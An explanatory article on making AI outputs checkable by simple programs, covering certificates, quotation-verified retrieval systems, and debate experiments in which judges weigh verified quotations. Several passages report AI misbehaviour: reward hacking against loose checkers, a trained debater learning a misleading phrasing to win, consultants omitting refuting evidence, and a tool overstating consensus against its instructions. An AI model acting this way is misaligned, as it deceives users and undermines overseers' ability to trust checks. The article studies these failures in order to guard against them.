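# Constraining AI outputs to forms a simple program can check

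## How a simple program can check what an AI says

Output checking lets people deploy an AI system without first having to trust it. They require its answers to come in a form that a short, fast program can test, and they discard any answer that fails. The form may be a quotation that must occur in a given document, a value of a declared type, a proof written for a proof-checking program, or computer code that must pass a set of tests. The approach relies on the fact that many problems are far harder to solve than to check.

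Factoring is the standard example. A computer can multiply two large primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty, and the company RSA published such numbers as a challenge. Stephen Weis factored one of them, the 270-digit RSA-896, in September 2026 with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 30 years.

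Checking the result takes very little computation. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the number and its two 135-digit factors on a web page, and anyone can multiply the factors and compare. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so RSA-896 should end in 391, and it does.

Nobody has to trust Claude or Weis to accept this. Two weeks earlier Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260", referring to a smaller challenge number. Lu claimed, perhaps as a joke, to have used only paper and pencil. Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, while kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credited GPUs and AI agents. However Lu found the number, anyone could confirm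 with one division that it divides RSA-260.

### The terms

A *checker* (called a *verifier* in many papers) is a program, far simpler than the model, that accepts or rejects an output by fixed rules. The *specification* states exactly what the checker tests. For RSA-896, it could require two whole numbers, each greater than 1, whose product is this 270-digit number. Some answers also need a *certificate*, which is extra material that lets the checker test them. If the question were only whether RSA-896 has such factors, the answer would be the single word "yes", and the two factors would be its certificate.

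A checker has *soundness* if it never accepts an output that breaks its rule, and *completeness* if it accepts every output that satisfies its rule. A checker can have both properties even if its rule is poor. For example, a checker that compares only the last three digits of the product can be sound by its own rule, but it will accept 919 and 489, whose product has six digits instead of the required 270 digits. An output that passes the check but is wrong by the standard people care about is a *false acceptance*. The difference between what the specification requires and what its users want is the *specification gap*.

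Even the full multiplication leaves a small gap, because users want prime factors and two numbers can have the right product without being prime. Anyone who believes that the company built each challenge number from exactly two primes needs no further check, since such a number splits in only one way. Anyone who doubts it has to test separately whether each factor is prime. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in an online catalogue of primes, lists the larger factor of RSA-260 as prime. The *trusted base* is all the software and assumptions that must be right for a passed check to mean anything. Here it includes the belief about the company, the multiplication routine and the checker's copy of the number.

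### Four kinds of checkable answer

The simplest checks use quotations. The model supports its answer with a passage copied from a source, and the checker searches the source for that exact string. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the answer or whose meaning changes without the surrounding sentences.

Typed outputs are answers in a fixed format, such as a date, a number within a range or one item from a list. A program can check the format afterwards, or it can prevent format errors by *constrained decoding*. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the format. The output always fits the format, but it can still give the wrong date.

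A simple program can check much more when the output is a formal proof. A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean, in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and its *kernel* is the small core that checks whether a proof is valid. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), puts Lean's main kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. It does not matter how a person, a search program or an AI model found the proof, because the kernel checks the proof itself. The weak point is *formalisation*, the translation of a statement from ordinary language into the formal one. For instance, Lean's mathematics library contains the school rule for the derivative of a power of x with no exceptions. The rule holds there even for the square root at zero, where no derivative exists, because Lean's convention assigns the value 0 to a missing derivative. A user who does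 not know this convention will think the kernel checked more than it did.

The last family is tests for computer code. The checker runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Tests are easy to write, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written software, describes a developer and a model that both miss the same awkward input, such as an empty list, so broken code passes. A proof can cover every input, but somebody must first state in full what the program should do. According to the essay, this is often harder than writing the program when the application is messy and real.

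### Certificates before AI

Computer scientists had this problem with their own programs. In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a popular library of algorithms, added a test for whether a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them) is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat page with no lines crossing. The method was well known to be correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent the developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, with a drawing of it that had no crossings. It took them some days to find the bug.

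Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a bare yes or no was not enough for such a question, and that a program should justify each answer in a way its user can easily check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues develop this idea into a general theory in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010). A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate with every answer, and a simple checker tests the certificate. The paper traces the practice back to al-Khwarizmi's partial check on multiplication. According to Mehlhorn, it became a design principle for LEDA in 1995 and got its name in 2003.

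Their first example is whether one can colour every point of a graph red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring, and the checker goes through the lines one by one. If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The user only has to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring. The programmer also needs to know that every graph without a colouring contains an odd loop. If that were false, the program would sometimes fail to find a certificate and the user would see a rejection, but the checker still wouldn't accept a wrong answer.

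Producing certificates can slow a program down, and some certificates are valid only if the input meets a certain condition. McConnell and colleagues estimate that certification slows planarity testing by a factor of between 2 and 10. Binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list, can certify that the number is absent by giving two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. This proves absence only if the list is sorted, and checking that would mean reading the whole list, which binary search is designed to avoid. In practice the user assumes the list is sorted, and that assumption becomes part of the trusted base.

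George Necula applied the pattern to code from unknown sources, which an operating system may need to run without letting it damage anything else in memory. Necula and Lee proposed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* that the supplier attach a proof of safety to the code, and Necula gave the technical details in *Proof-Carrying Code* in 1997. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions on each. The supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's software goes through the code instruction by instruction to derive a logical formula whose truth guarantees safety, then checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula. Because the recipient derives the formula, the supplier cannot substitute a proof of something easier. A package that has been tampered with is usually rejected,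 and if it still passes, the altered code is also safe.

Necula's main worked example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The proof establishes that the routine reads only memory it is allowed to read and that it returns an integer, but not that the integer is the sum. A routine that returned zero for every list would satisfy the same policy. The scheme is meant to guarantee safety, and it does, but the example is a clear early case of a specification gap.

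### How often an accepted answer is right

An AI model can take the place of Necula's untrusted supplier. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the model's reliability affects only how long the user waits for an answer that passes. Otherwise, it also greatly affects how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong, and a short calculation shows how much.

Let p be the share of the model's outputs that are right, c the chance that the checker accepts a right output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Out of N outputs, Np are right, and the checker accepts Npc of those. The other N(1 − p) are wrong, and the checker accepts N(1 − p)f of them. Dividing the accepted right outputs by all accepted outputs, N cancels:

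share of accepted outputs that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

When a checker accepts every right output (c = 1) and one wrong output in fifty (f = 0.02), the share of accepted outputs that are right depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right half the time, then out of 10,000 outputs the checker accepts all 5,000 right ones and 100 of the wrong ones, so 98% of the accepted outputs are right. If the model is right once in a hundred times, the same checker accepts 100 right outputs and 198 wrong ones, so about 34% are right. The table gives the share for some other values, with c = 1 throughout.

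| Share of outputs that are right (p) | f = 0.2 | f = 0.02 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 34% | 91% |

A passed check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by c/f, where c is the chance that a right answer passes and f is the chance that a wrong one does. Here c/f is 50, which turns even odds into 50 to 1 but odds of 1 to 99 into only about 1 to 2. If a model is right once in a hundred times and a user wants 99% of accepted answers to be right, f needs to be about one in ten thousand.

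Rejecting right outputs is a less serious fault. When f = 0, a low c only means more attempts. When f is above zero, a low c also lowers quality. If the checker in the example accepted only half of the right outputs, the 34% would drop to 20%. Because f counts false acceptances by the users' standard, a checker that is sound by its own rule can still have a high f if its specification is loose.

### Why trying again does not repair this

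Drawing new answers from a weak model until one passes helps the user get an answer, but it doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right. If every draw has the same p, c and f, the first output to pass is right with the same probability as any other output that passes. In the example with p = 0.01, the checker accepts about 3% of outputs, so the user waits for about 34 draws on average and gets an answer that is wrong two times out of three. More computing power does not change that error rate. A model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt would be more reliable, even without a checker.

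Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested AI-written solutions to two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each collection has an original set of tests and a later, much larger one. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed the larger set. They sampled at least 200 solutions per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often, and the relation was nearly linear across several model families. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model, even with unlimited attempts.

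The false acceptances were mostly ordinary bugs. One exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. A solution that converted decimals to whole numbers passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another solution failed on an empty list, which the original tests did not include.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rises with the number of attempts, even though each draw is independent of the last. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose, with f = 0.02 as before, that half of a set of tasks has p = 0.5 and the other half p = 0.01. After one attempt per task, 94% of accepted answers are right, since nearly all of them come from the easy half. The easy tasks soon have accepted answers, so the remaining attempts all go to the hard ones. By the time every task has an accepted answer, 66% of the accepted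 answers are right.

Whether those extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In this invented example, they also raise the share of tasks answered correctly from about a quarter to two thirds, so a user who loses nothing by a wrong answer should keep trying. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy is to stop after three attempts. The real data were similar. At the same ratio, and ignoring computing time, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, and at high enough ratios it was better not to try at all. Wrong answers increased quickly with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

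These models are now old, and current ones would solve far more of these exercises at the first attempt. But the ceiling comes from arithmetic and does not depend on the generation of model. People resample mostly on problems where the model usually fails, which have a low p. Lowering f, for instance with tests that cover more inputs, raises the ceiling.

### When the model searches for what passes

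The value of f is an average over the wrong outputs that a particular model tends to produce, so it changes when those outputs change. Until now, we have treated it as a fixed property of the checker.

*The Specification Spectrum* describes a test that checks a sorting function by running it on thousands of random lists and confirming that no entry in the result is larger than the next. That rule alone accepts a function that always returns an empty list. Someone who measured f on ordinary faulty sorting code would rarely see such a function and would report a low value. But a system that tries many variants and keeps whatever passes may well find it, since it is shorter than any real sorting function and always passes.

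Training can have the same effect on a larger scale. Developers often reward a model for outputs that a checker accepts, or collect accepted outputs and train the next model on them. In both cases, an accepted wrong output counts as much as a right one. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.02, two thirds of the collected examples would be wrong in ways the checker misses. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit a checker's weaknesses, though they ran no training experiments. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It requires no intention to deceive. Freer and Subramanian make the same point about proofs, noting that a model that aims only to produce Lean code that compiles may leave a placeholder where a proof is missing.

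By the formula, if training leaves p at 0.5 but raises f from 0.02 to 0.5, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 98% to 67%. If f reaches 1, that share equals p, and passing the check gives no information about whether an answer is right. Meanwhile, the pass rate rises from 51% to 100%, so a developer who watches only that number will see steady improvement. An estimate of f from before training, or from a different model, is therefore unreliable for the model in use. Someone has to measure f again on that model's own accepted outputs, using a stricter standard than the checker's.

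## Question answering with quotations checked against the source

Many AI systems answer questions from a set of documents, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines or the results of a web search. A search program first picks out passages that seem relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The answer can be wrong even when the passages are right, so developers often want the model to support it with quotations. They can make sure the quotations are real in two ways. The model can write out a quotation, which a program then searches for in the source, or it can name only the passage and let a program copy the text from a database.

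### Searching for what the model wrote

In the first design, the model returns a claim, the name of a document and a quotation. The checker opens the document, puts its text and the quotation into a common form (for instance, by replacing every line break with a space) and searches the document for the quotation as one unbroken string.

Suppose a trial report contains the sentence "The drug did not reduce mortality in patients over 65." If a model quotes it as "The drug reduced mortality in patients over 65," the quotation fails the check because that string does not appear in the report. But the fragment "reduce mortality in patients over 65" passes because it appears word for word, and the model can use it to support the claim that the drug saves older patients' lives. This is a false acceptance, even though the checker applied its rule correctly.

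*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. The model had 280 billion parameters and answered questions from Google Search results. Once it produced a special marker to open a quotation, constrained decoding allowed only text that matched a retrieved document. Without this constraint, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time. The constraint made every quotation genuine, but human raters still had to judge whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. Answers met both standards 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that asked for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the rates rose to 90% and 80%.

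Current models can copy text well without such a constraint. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Each tool filled in a database with a supporting quotation for every article, and a script then searched for the quotations. It found all 100 from OpenAI's Codex, all 101 from Anthropic's Claude Code and 94 of the 101 from Google's NotebookLM. The tools were much worse at judging what they had quoted. Of the 84 articles that mention the plume only in passing, the tools classed 40% to 79% as substantial discussions of it.

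Models can also learn to quote without being given a document. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce text from Wikipedia that they had presumably seen in training. They scored each answer by the share of its overlapping 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia. Their method, Quote-Tuning, samples several answers to each question, pairs a high-scoring one with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and trains the model to prefer the first. On questions that people had typed into Google, the score of a small Llama 2 model rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. When a related model continued Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. The first model also became somewhat more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

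That gain is probably due in large part to the quality of Wikipedia, because the score only counts copied text. If the trusted collection held the trial report, the fragment "reduce mortality in patients over 65" would score 100%. Even "The drug did reduce mortality in patients over 65", with the "not" removed, would score 52%, because 13 of its 25 windows lie wholly after the cut. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones.

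### Letting a program supply the text

Matt Yeung and colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, call the second design deterministic quoting. Their program cuts the documents into pieces of about a paragraph and gives each piece a unique reference. The model receives the relevant pieces with their references and cites the reference for each passage it quotes. The program then discards any quotation text the model has written and inserts the original text stored under that reference, so the model cannot alter the quoted text. The user sees the quotation on a blue background. If the reference matches nothing, the program treats the quotation as invalid.

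Invetech compared this with an ordinary system in a preliminary test of 60 cases. The blue boxes contained no invented text, as the design guarantees. Invented statements outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven cases to one, so chance may explain part of the drop. The quoted passage was relevant 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary system, which means about one quotation in twelve was genuine but irrelevant.

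The lookup also discards the model's own version of the quotation. If that version differs from the original, the model may have misread the passage, and the sentence it wrote beside the quotation may rest on that misreading. A program could easily compare the two versions first and flag any answer where they differ.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a commercial version, offered as a feature of its Claude models. The service splits documents into sentences, the model points to one or more of them in a standard format, and ordinary software turns the pointer into quoted text and a location. Simon Willison, a software developer, presents the feature as a ready-made form of Yeung's pattern. Anthropic has said the pointers are guaranteed to be valid. It does not guarantee that every statement has one, and it tells developers who extract several values from a document to check that each one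 has a citation.

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, goes further by building the answer itself from quotations. A model selects passages that answer the question, and the program arranges them in a template. If the model is a general language model, it writes the passages out, so a program has to match them to the source, as in the first design. A small classifier doesn't need this check because it only labels words already in the source. According to *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025), an article introducing the system, a language model writes the template by default, which leaves some unchecked words around the quotations. The article recommends ordinary RAG for questions that need interpretation or combine several sources, such as what the main themes of a collection are.

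In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the system to more than 100,000 research papers on language technology and tested how well models choose what to quote. They generated 20 search queries, retrieved five passages for each and read all 100 passages themselves. They judged 47 passages relevant and marked the 78 stretches of text that best answered the queries. In the table, precision is the share of a model's selected words that the researchers had also marked, recall is the share of the marked words that the model selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

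| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained for the task | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select more broadly | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The classifier has only 150 million parameters and learned from examples labelled by a much larger model. It did best mainly because it often selected nothing. Of the 100 passages, 53 were irrelevant; the classifier left 60 unmarked, while Mistral Small left 35. For a query about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection, four of the other models quoted a passage that discusses a hate speech dataset at length but never mentions downsampling. The test is small, and Recski and colleagues concede that some of the passages required expertise in the subfield. Still, even the best model missed more than half of the words the researchers wanted,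 and about a third of what it selected was not what they wanted.

### What counts as the same words

How well the first design works depends heavily on its matching rule. A strict comparison rejects many accurate quotations because PDF files break words at line ends and often store characters in unusual forms. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore used a script that ignored hyphenation, line numbering and spacing, and tried three ways of extracting the text from each file.

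Small changes to the matching rule can greatly affect how many quotations pass. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models that draft education plans and quote parents' concerns from interview transcripts. Its checker removed all spaces and applied NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces variant forms of a character with a common one. Under this rule, 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 40.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's matched the transcript. When the researchers also ignored punctuation, both figures rose to 59.4%, an increase of about 19 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions had not told the models to quote exactly, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurately the models can quote.

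Each relaxation also lets some altered text through. Removing spaces makes "not able" and "notable" the same string, and removing punctuation does the same to "1.5 mg" and "15 mg". NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105. A checker for medical or financial documents should probably leave numbers unchanged.

A checker that treats an ellipsis as ordinary text will reject nearly every quotation shortened with one. It can instead split the quotation at the ellipsis, search for each piece, and require the pieces to occur in order and close together. This stops a model from joining sentences from different chapters, but the model could still shorten "The drug did not reduce mortality in patients over 65" to "The drug … reduce mortality in patients over 65" and pass the check. Banning ellipses is safer, and the model can always give two separate quotations instead.

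Approximate matching is even riskier. The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a passage is at least 0.8. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. "The drug did reduce mortality in patients over 65" scores 0.96 against the trial sentence. The rule also rejects accurate quotations, because the code compares each one with the whole passage. A perfectly copied sentence reaches 0.8 only if it makes up at least two thirds of the passage.

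*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that compares new research papers with earlier ones and sets the threshold for a verified quotation at a confidence score of 0.6. As a precaution, the system withdraws any finding that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty if no quotation supporting the finding passes. But no threshold of this kind can reliably catch a quotation that adds or drops a single "not". Approximate matching is better suited to finding the passage the model probably meant, so that the program can then show the source's own words. Invetech suggests it for this purpose.

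### What a genuine quotation leaves open

An exact search of the named document catches invented and altered wording, and also genuine wording taken from another source. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked NotebookLM for a written review of the same articles, it took a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript of one article and attributed it to the article itself. A checker that accepts a match anywhere on the web could have passed that sentence.

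Both designs can prevent selective fragments by making the smallest quotable unit a whole sentence, as Anthropic's service does for plain text and PDF files. The quotation from the trial report would then include the words "did not". A whole sentence can still mislead without the text around it. If a report says "Earlier researchers drew the following conclusion", states that conclusion and then refutes it, a quotation of the middle sentence matches the source exactly but gives a view that the report rejects. Larger units reduce this problem but give the user more to read.

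A matching quotation also doesn't show that the source is right. Several of the Spanish plume articles describe the plume as a warm, moist layer, although the paper that first described it meant warm, dry air above a moist layer. One of the AI-written reviews repeated the mistake. Menick and colleagues warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true" and found that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

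The checker also ignores the model's own sentences and any source text the model leaves out. If the trial report had a second table with the opposite result, an answer that quoted only the first would pass. All three tools in the Spanish plume study overstated how far the literature agrees. One used the phrase "absolute consensus", although it had been told not to call anything a consensus unless the sources showed one.

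### How often citations fail to support the claim

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) comes closest to measuring this gap, because it looks at clinical claims whose quotations had already passed a word-for-word check. Another language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims. By a strict standard, they supported 36.2% of claims from GPT-4.1 mini, 62.4% from GPT-5.4 mini and 79.0% from GPT-5 mini; by a lenient standard, 87.4%, 99.5% and 99.8%. This suggests that the quotations were nearly always relevant to the claim but often did not cover all of it. Longer claims tended to do worse. For GPT-5.4 mini, the quotations met the strict standard for 77% of claims under 25 words and 52% of those with 35 or more.

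Other studies look at links to web pages, which guarantee less than quotations do. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports by 14 models. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts they were cited for. This share fell as the models did more research. When uses of search and other tools rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method is somewhat harsh because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counts uncertain cases as failures.

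Two studies estimated how often claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, lack support, and their results differ by a factor of three. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them, contradicting about 4% and not addressing 7%. The AI company Oumi found that a third of claims lacked support. The studies may well have differed in their questions, in how they divided answers into claims and in how strictly they judged those claims.

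A claim can be true even if the cited page does not support it. Search Engine Land reports that a newspaper's analysis of AI Overviews found answers became more accurate between October and February, while the share of correct answers that the cited pages did not support rose from 37% to 56%. Google disputes the analysis. An answer can also cite the wrong page for a claim that another page supports. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims were supported by a different page cited in the same answer. Others were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

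In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports that 13.0% of AI agents' citations to publications pointed to the wrong paper, as did 20.3% of their references to registered clinical trials. A checker that only confirms that an identifier exists would accept these.

Most of these percentages come from language models acting as judges, and those judges make mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models by replacing correct page references in legal writing with other pages from the same case. In the basic setup, the models detected between 36.5% and 60.6% of the swaps. They tended to accept a page on the same dispute without checking whether it made the precise point. GPT-4o detected the most swaps but also wrongly flagged 35% of the correct citations. The published percentages are therefore more useful for comparing systems scored by the same judge than as exact error rates.

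### Whether readers check

Defenders of quotation can reply that the checker is meant only to confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, leaving a person to judge whether they support the claim. Comparing one sentence with one claim takes a few seconds, much less time than reading a whole source, and Menick and colleagues gave this as a reason for using quotations instead of links. The argument works well for paid raters and for researchers who go through a database row by row, but for ordinary users it depends on whether they make the comparison.

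Readers mostly don't check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw answers with citations, and some of those citations were links chosen at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. People who checked an answer's citations trusted it less, perhaps because they checked the answers they already doubted.

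Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, in which 12 students used nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in each system, and their average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems. But *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer. Some still relied on the answers too much.

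These experiments mostly measured what people did with links. Readers can see a printed quotation without clicking, so more of them may notice when it has nothing to do with the claim. But a quick look does not help with the mortality example, because the fragment "reduce mortality in patients over 65" seems to fully support the claim. Only someone who opens the report will find the missing "did not". An interface that shows the whole sentence, with its neighbours in grey, would show the missing words with almost no extra effort from the reader.

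Omitted evidence needs a different remedy, because readers cannot notice a passage they are not shown. The interface in *Attribution Gradients* (2025) places excerpts that contradict a claim next to those that support it. A person or a program still has to find the contradicting excerpts. One proposal is to have a second model do this by arguing the other side, and to require it to quote word for word too.

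## Debates with verified quotations from a text the judge cannot read

A model that argues the other side has an incentive to look for the passages its opponent left out. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this arrangement, called debate, in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers have studied debate mainly as a way to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors, in the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

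To test this, researchers need questions with known answers and a judge who knows less than the debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created this gap by hiding a text from the judge. They took questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. They kept only questions that everyone answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half did with 45 seconds to read the story. Each debate set the right answer against the most tempting wrong one. The debaters had the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and the judge had only the question, the two answers and the debate.

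### How a debate runs

Each debate has three rounds. In each round, both debaters read the earlier rounds and then write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. Their instructions advise them to open with a case that makes sense to someone who hasn't read the story, then criticise the opponent's argument, and finally answer the opponent's criticism. Both sides get the same instructions apart from the assigned answer, so the instructions don't reveal which answer is wrong. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, chose the most persuasive one.

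The debaters put their quotations between special tags. A checker searches the story for each one, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified or unverified. The judge sees both kinds but is told to trust only the verified ones. Human judges see verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The opponent also sees the marks and can attack an argument that lacks verified quotations.

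Khan and colleagues compared debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge or a stand-in questions it between rounds. That answer is wrong half the time. The consultant has the same quotation tool as a debater and twice as many words per round, so the judge reads about as much as in a debate.

### What the opponent adds

The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer. Guessing would give 50%.

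| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. For the human trials, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, selected by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The main test collected 953 judgements on 47 questions. Human accuracy without help was measured on a different set of questions, so comparing debate with consultancy is more reliable than comparing either with unaided judges. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

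Both protocols used the same quotation checker, so the checker can't explain the gap between them. A consultant with the wrong answer could choose genuine quotations that seemed to support it and leave out the ones that refuted it. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) treats misleading choice of evidence as a general problem for AI oversight.

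An opponent helps with this only if it finds the missing passage. Human judges got 12% of debates wrong, and in 67% of those cases the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often it had left out a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. Some answers were hard to prove by quotation because they depended on something the story only implied.

When Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by selecting from more drafts, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, where no opponent argues back. The finding in the paper's title therefore holds only for debates.

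### What the marks add

Khan and colleagues also tried limiting what the debaters could write. GPT-4-Turbo judges did best when debaters could use only quotations, worse when they could also use unchecked arguments, as in the standard setup, and worst when they could use only arguments. Khan and colleagues explain that a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations, and that any free text helps it persuade. They kept the arguments because debates made only of quotations are unnatural to read.

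That comparison removes the quotations and the check together, so it doesn't show how much the marks matter. Another experiment tested this by changing one side's marks from verified to unverified, without altering the words, in debates on 150 questions. With the first set of instructions, this had almost no effect, because the model judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. After the researchers explained the marks more explicitly and told the judge to consider them in its reasoning, its accuracy was high when the wrong side lost its verified marks and low when the right side did.

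The checker had worked correctly, but the judge received its result only as advice. A program that deleted every quotation that failed the check would not depend on the judge's attention, but it would also delete accurate quotations that the checker had wrongly rejected. A judge who sees those quotations with a warning can still consider them. Humans seem to have needed less prompting to look at the evidence. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

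### Anthropic's trained debaters

An earlier experiment at Anthropic used the same kind of marks and trained the models to debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes debaters based on Claude 2 that each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Training rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge preferred the answer it defended. The judge, also a model, was trained on the correct answers at the same time.

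On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. Most of the improvement probably came from training the judge, since stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) was the first paper to report that training the debaters improved the judge's accuracy.

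Before the Anthropic judge was also being trained, the debater learned a phrasing that persuaded it. The debater would concede that the right answer looked correct at first glance, then claim that a closer look favoured the wrong one. This is a small case of reward hacking, and a quotation checker cannot catch it because the misleading phrasing is outside the quotations.

In one published debate, a verified quotation supports the wrong answer. The question is where a character named Dan takes another character, Blote, in a flying machine, and the choices are a time machine factory and a prison. The debater arguing for the factory quotes Blote, who on arrival supposes that he is in the assembly area and remarks on the machines' "bar-type construction". The checker marks the quotation as verified because Blote does say it. But the right answer is the prison, and Blote has evidently mistaken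 cell bars for machinery.

The debater for the prison quotes a passage in which the machine passes through a barred door, and the checker marks the quotation as unverified. The checker's matching rule was strict enough to reject quotations with harmless copying errors, which is probably what happened here. A judge who followed the instruction to trust only verified quotations would have good reason to choose the factory. The false acceptance and the false rejection both favour the wrong answer, and both can happen without a debater inventing anything.

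### Whether the task was too well suited to quotation

Quotation works unusually well with these stories because one short text contains everything that decides the question, and the judge knows nothing about it, so any genuine sentence is useful. People who supervise an advanced AI system may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow its reasoning, in which case a verified quotation would not help them much.

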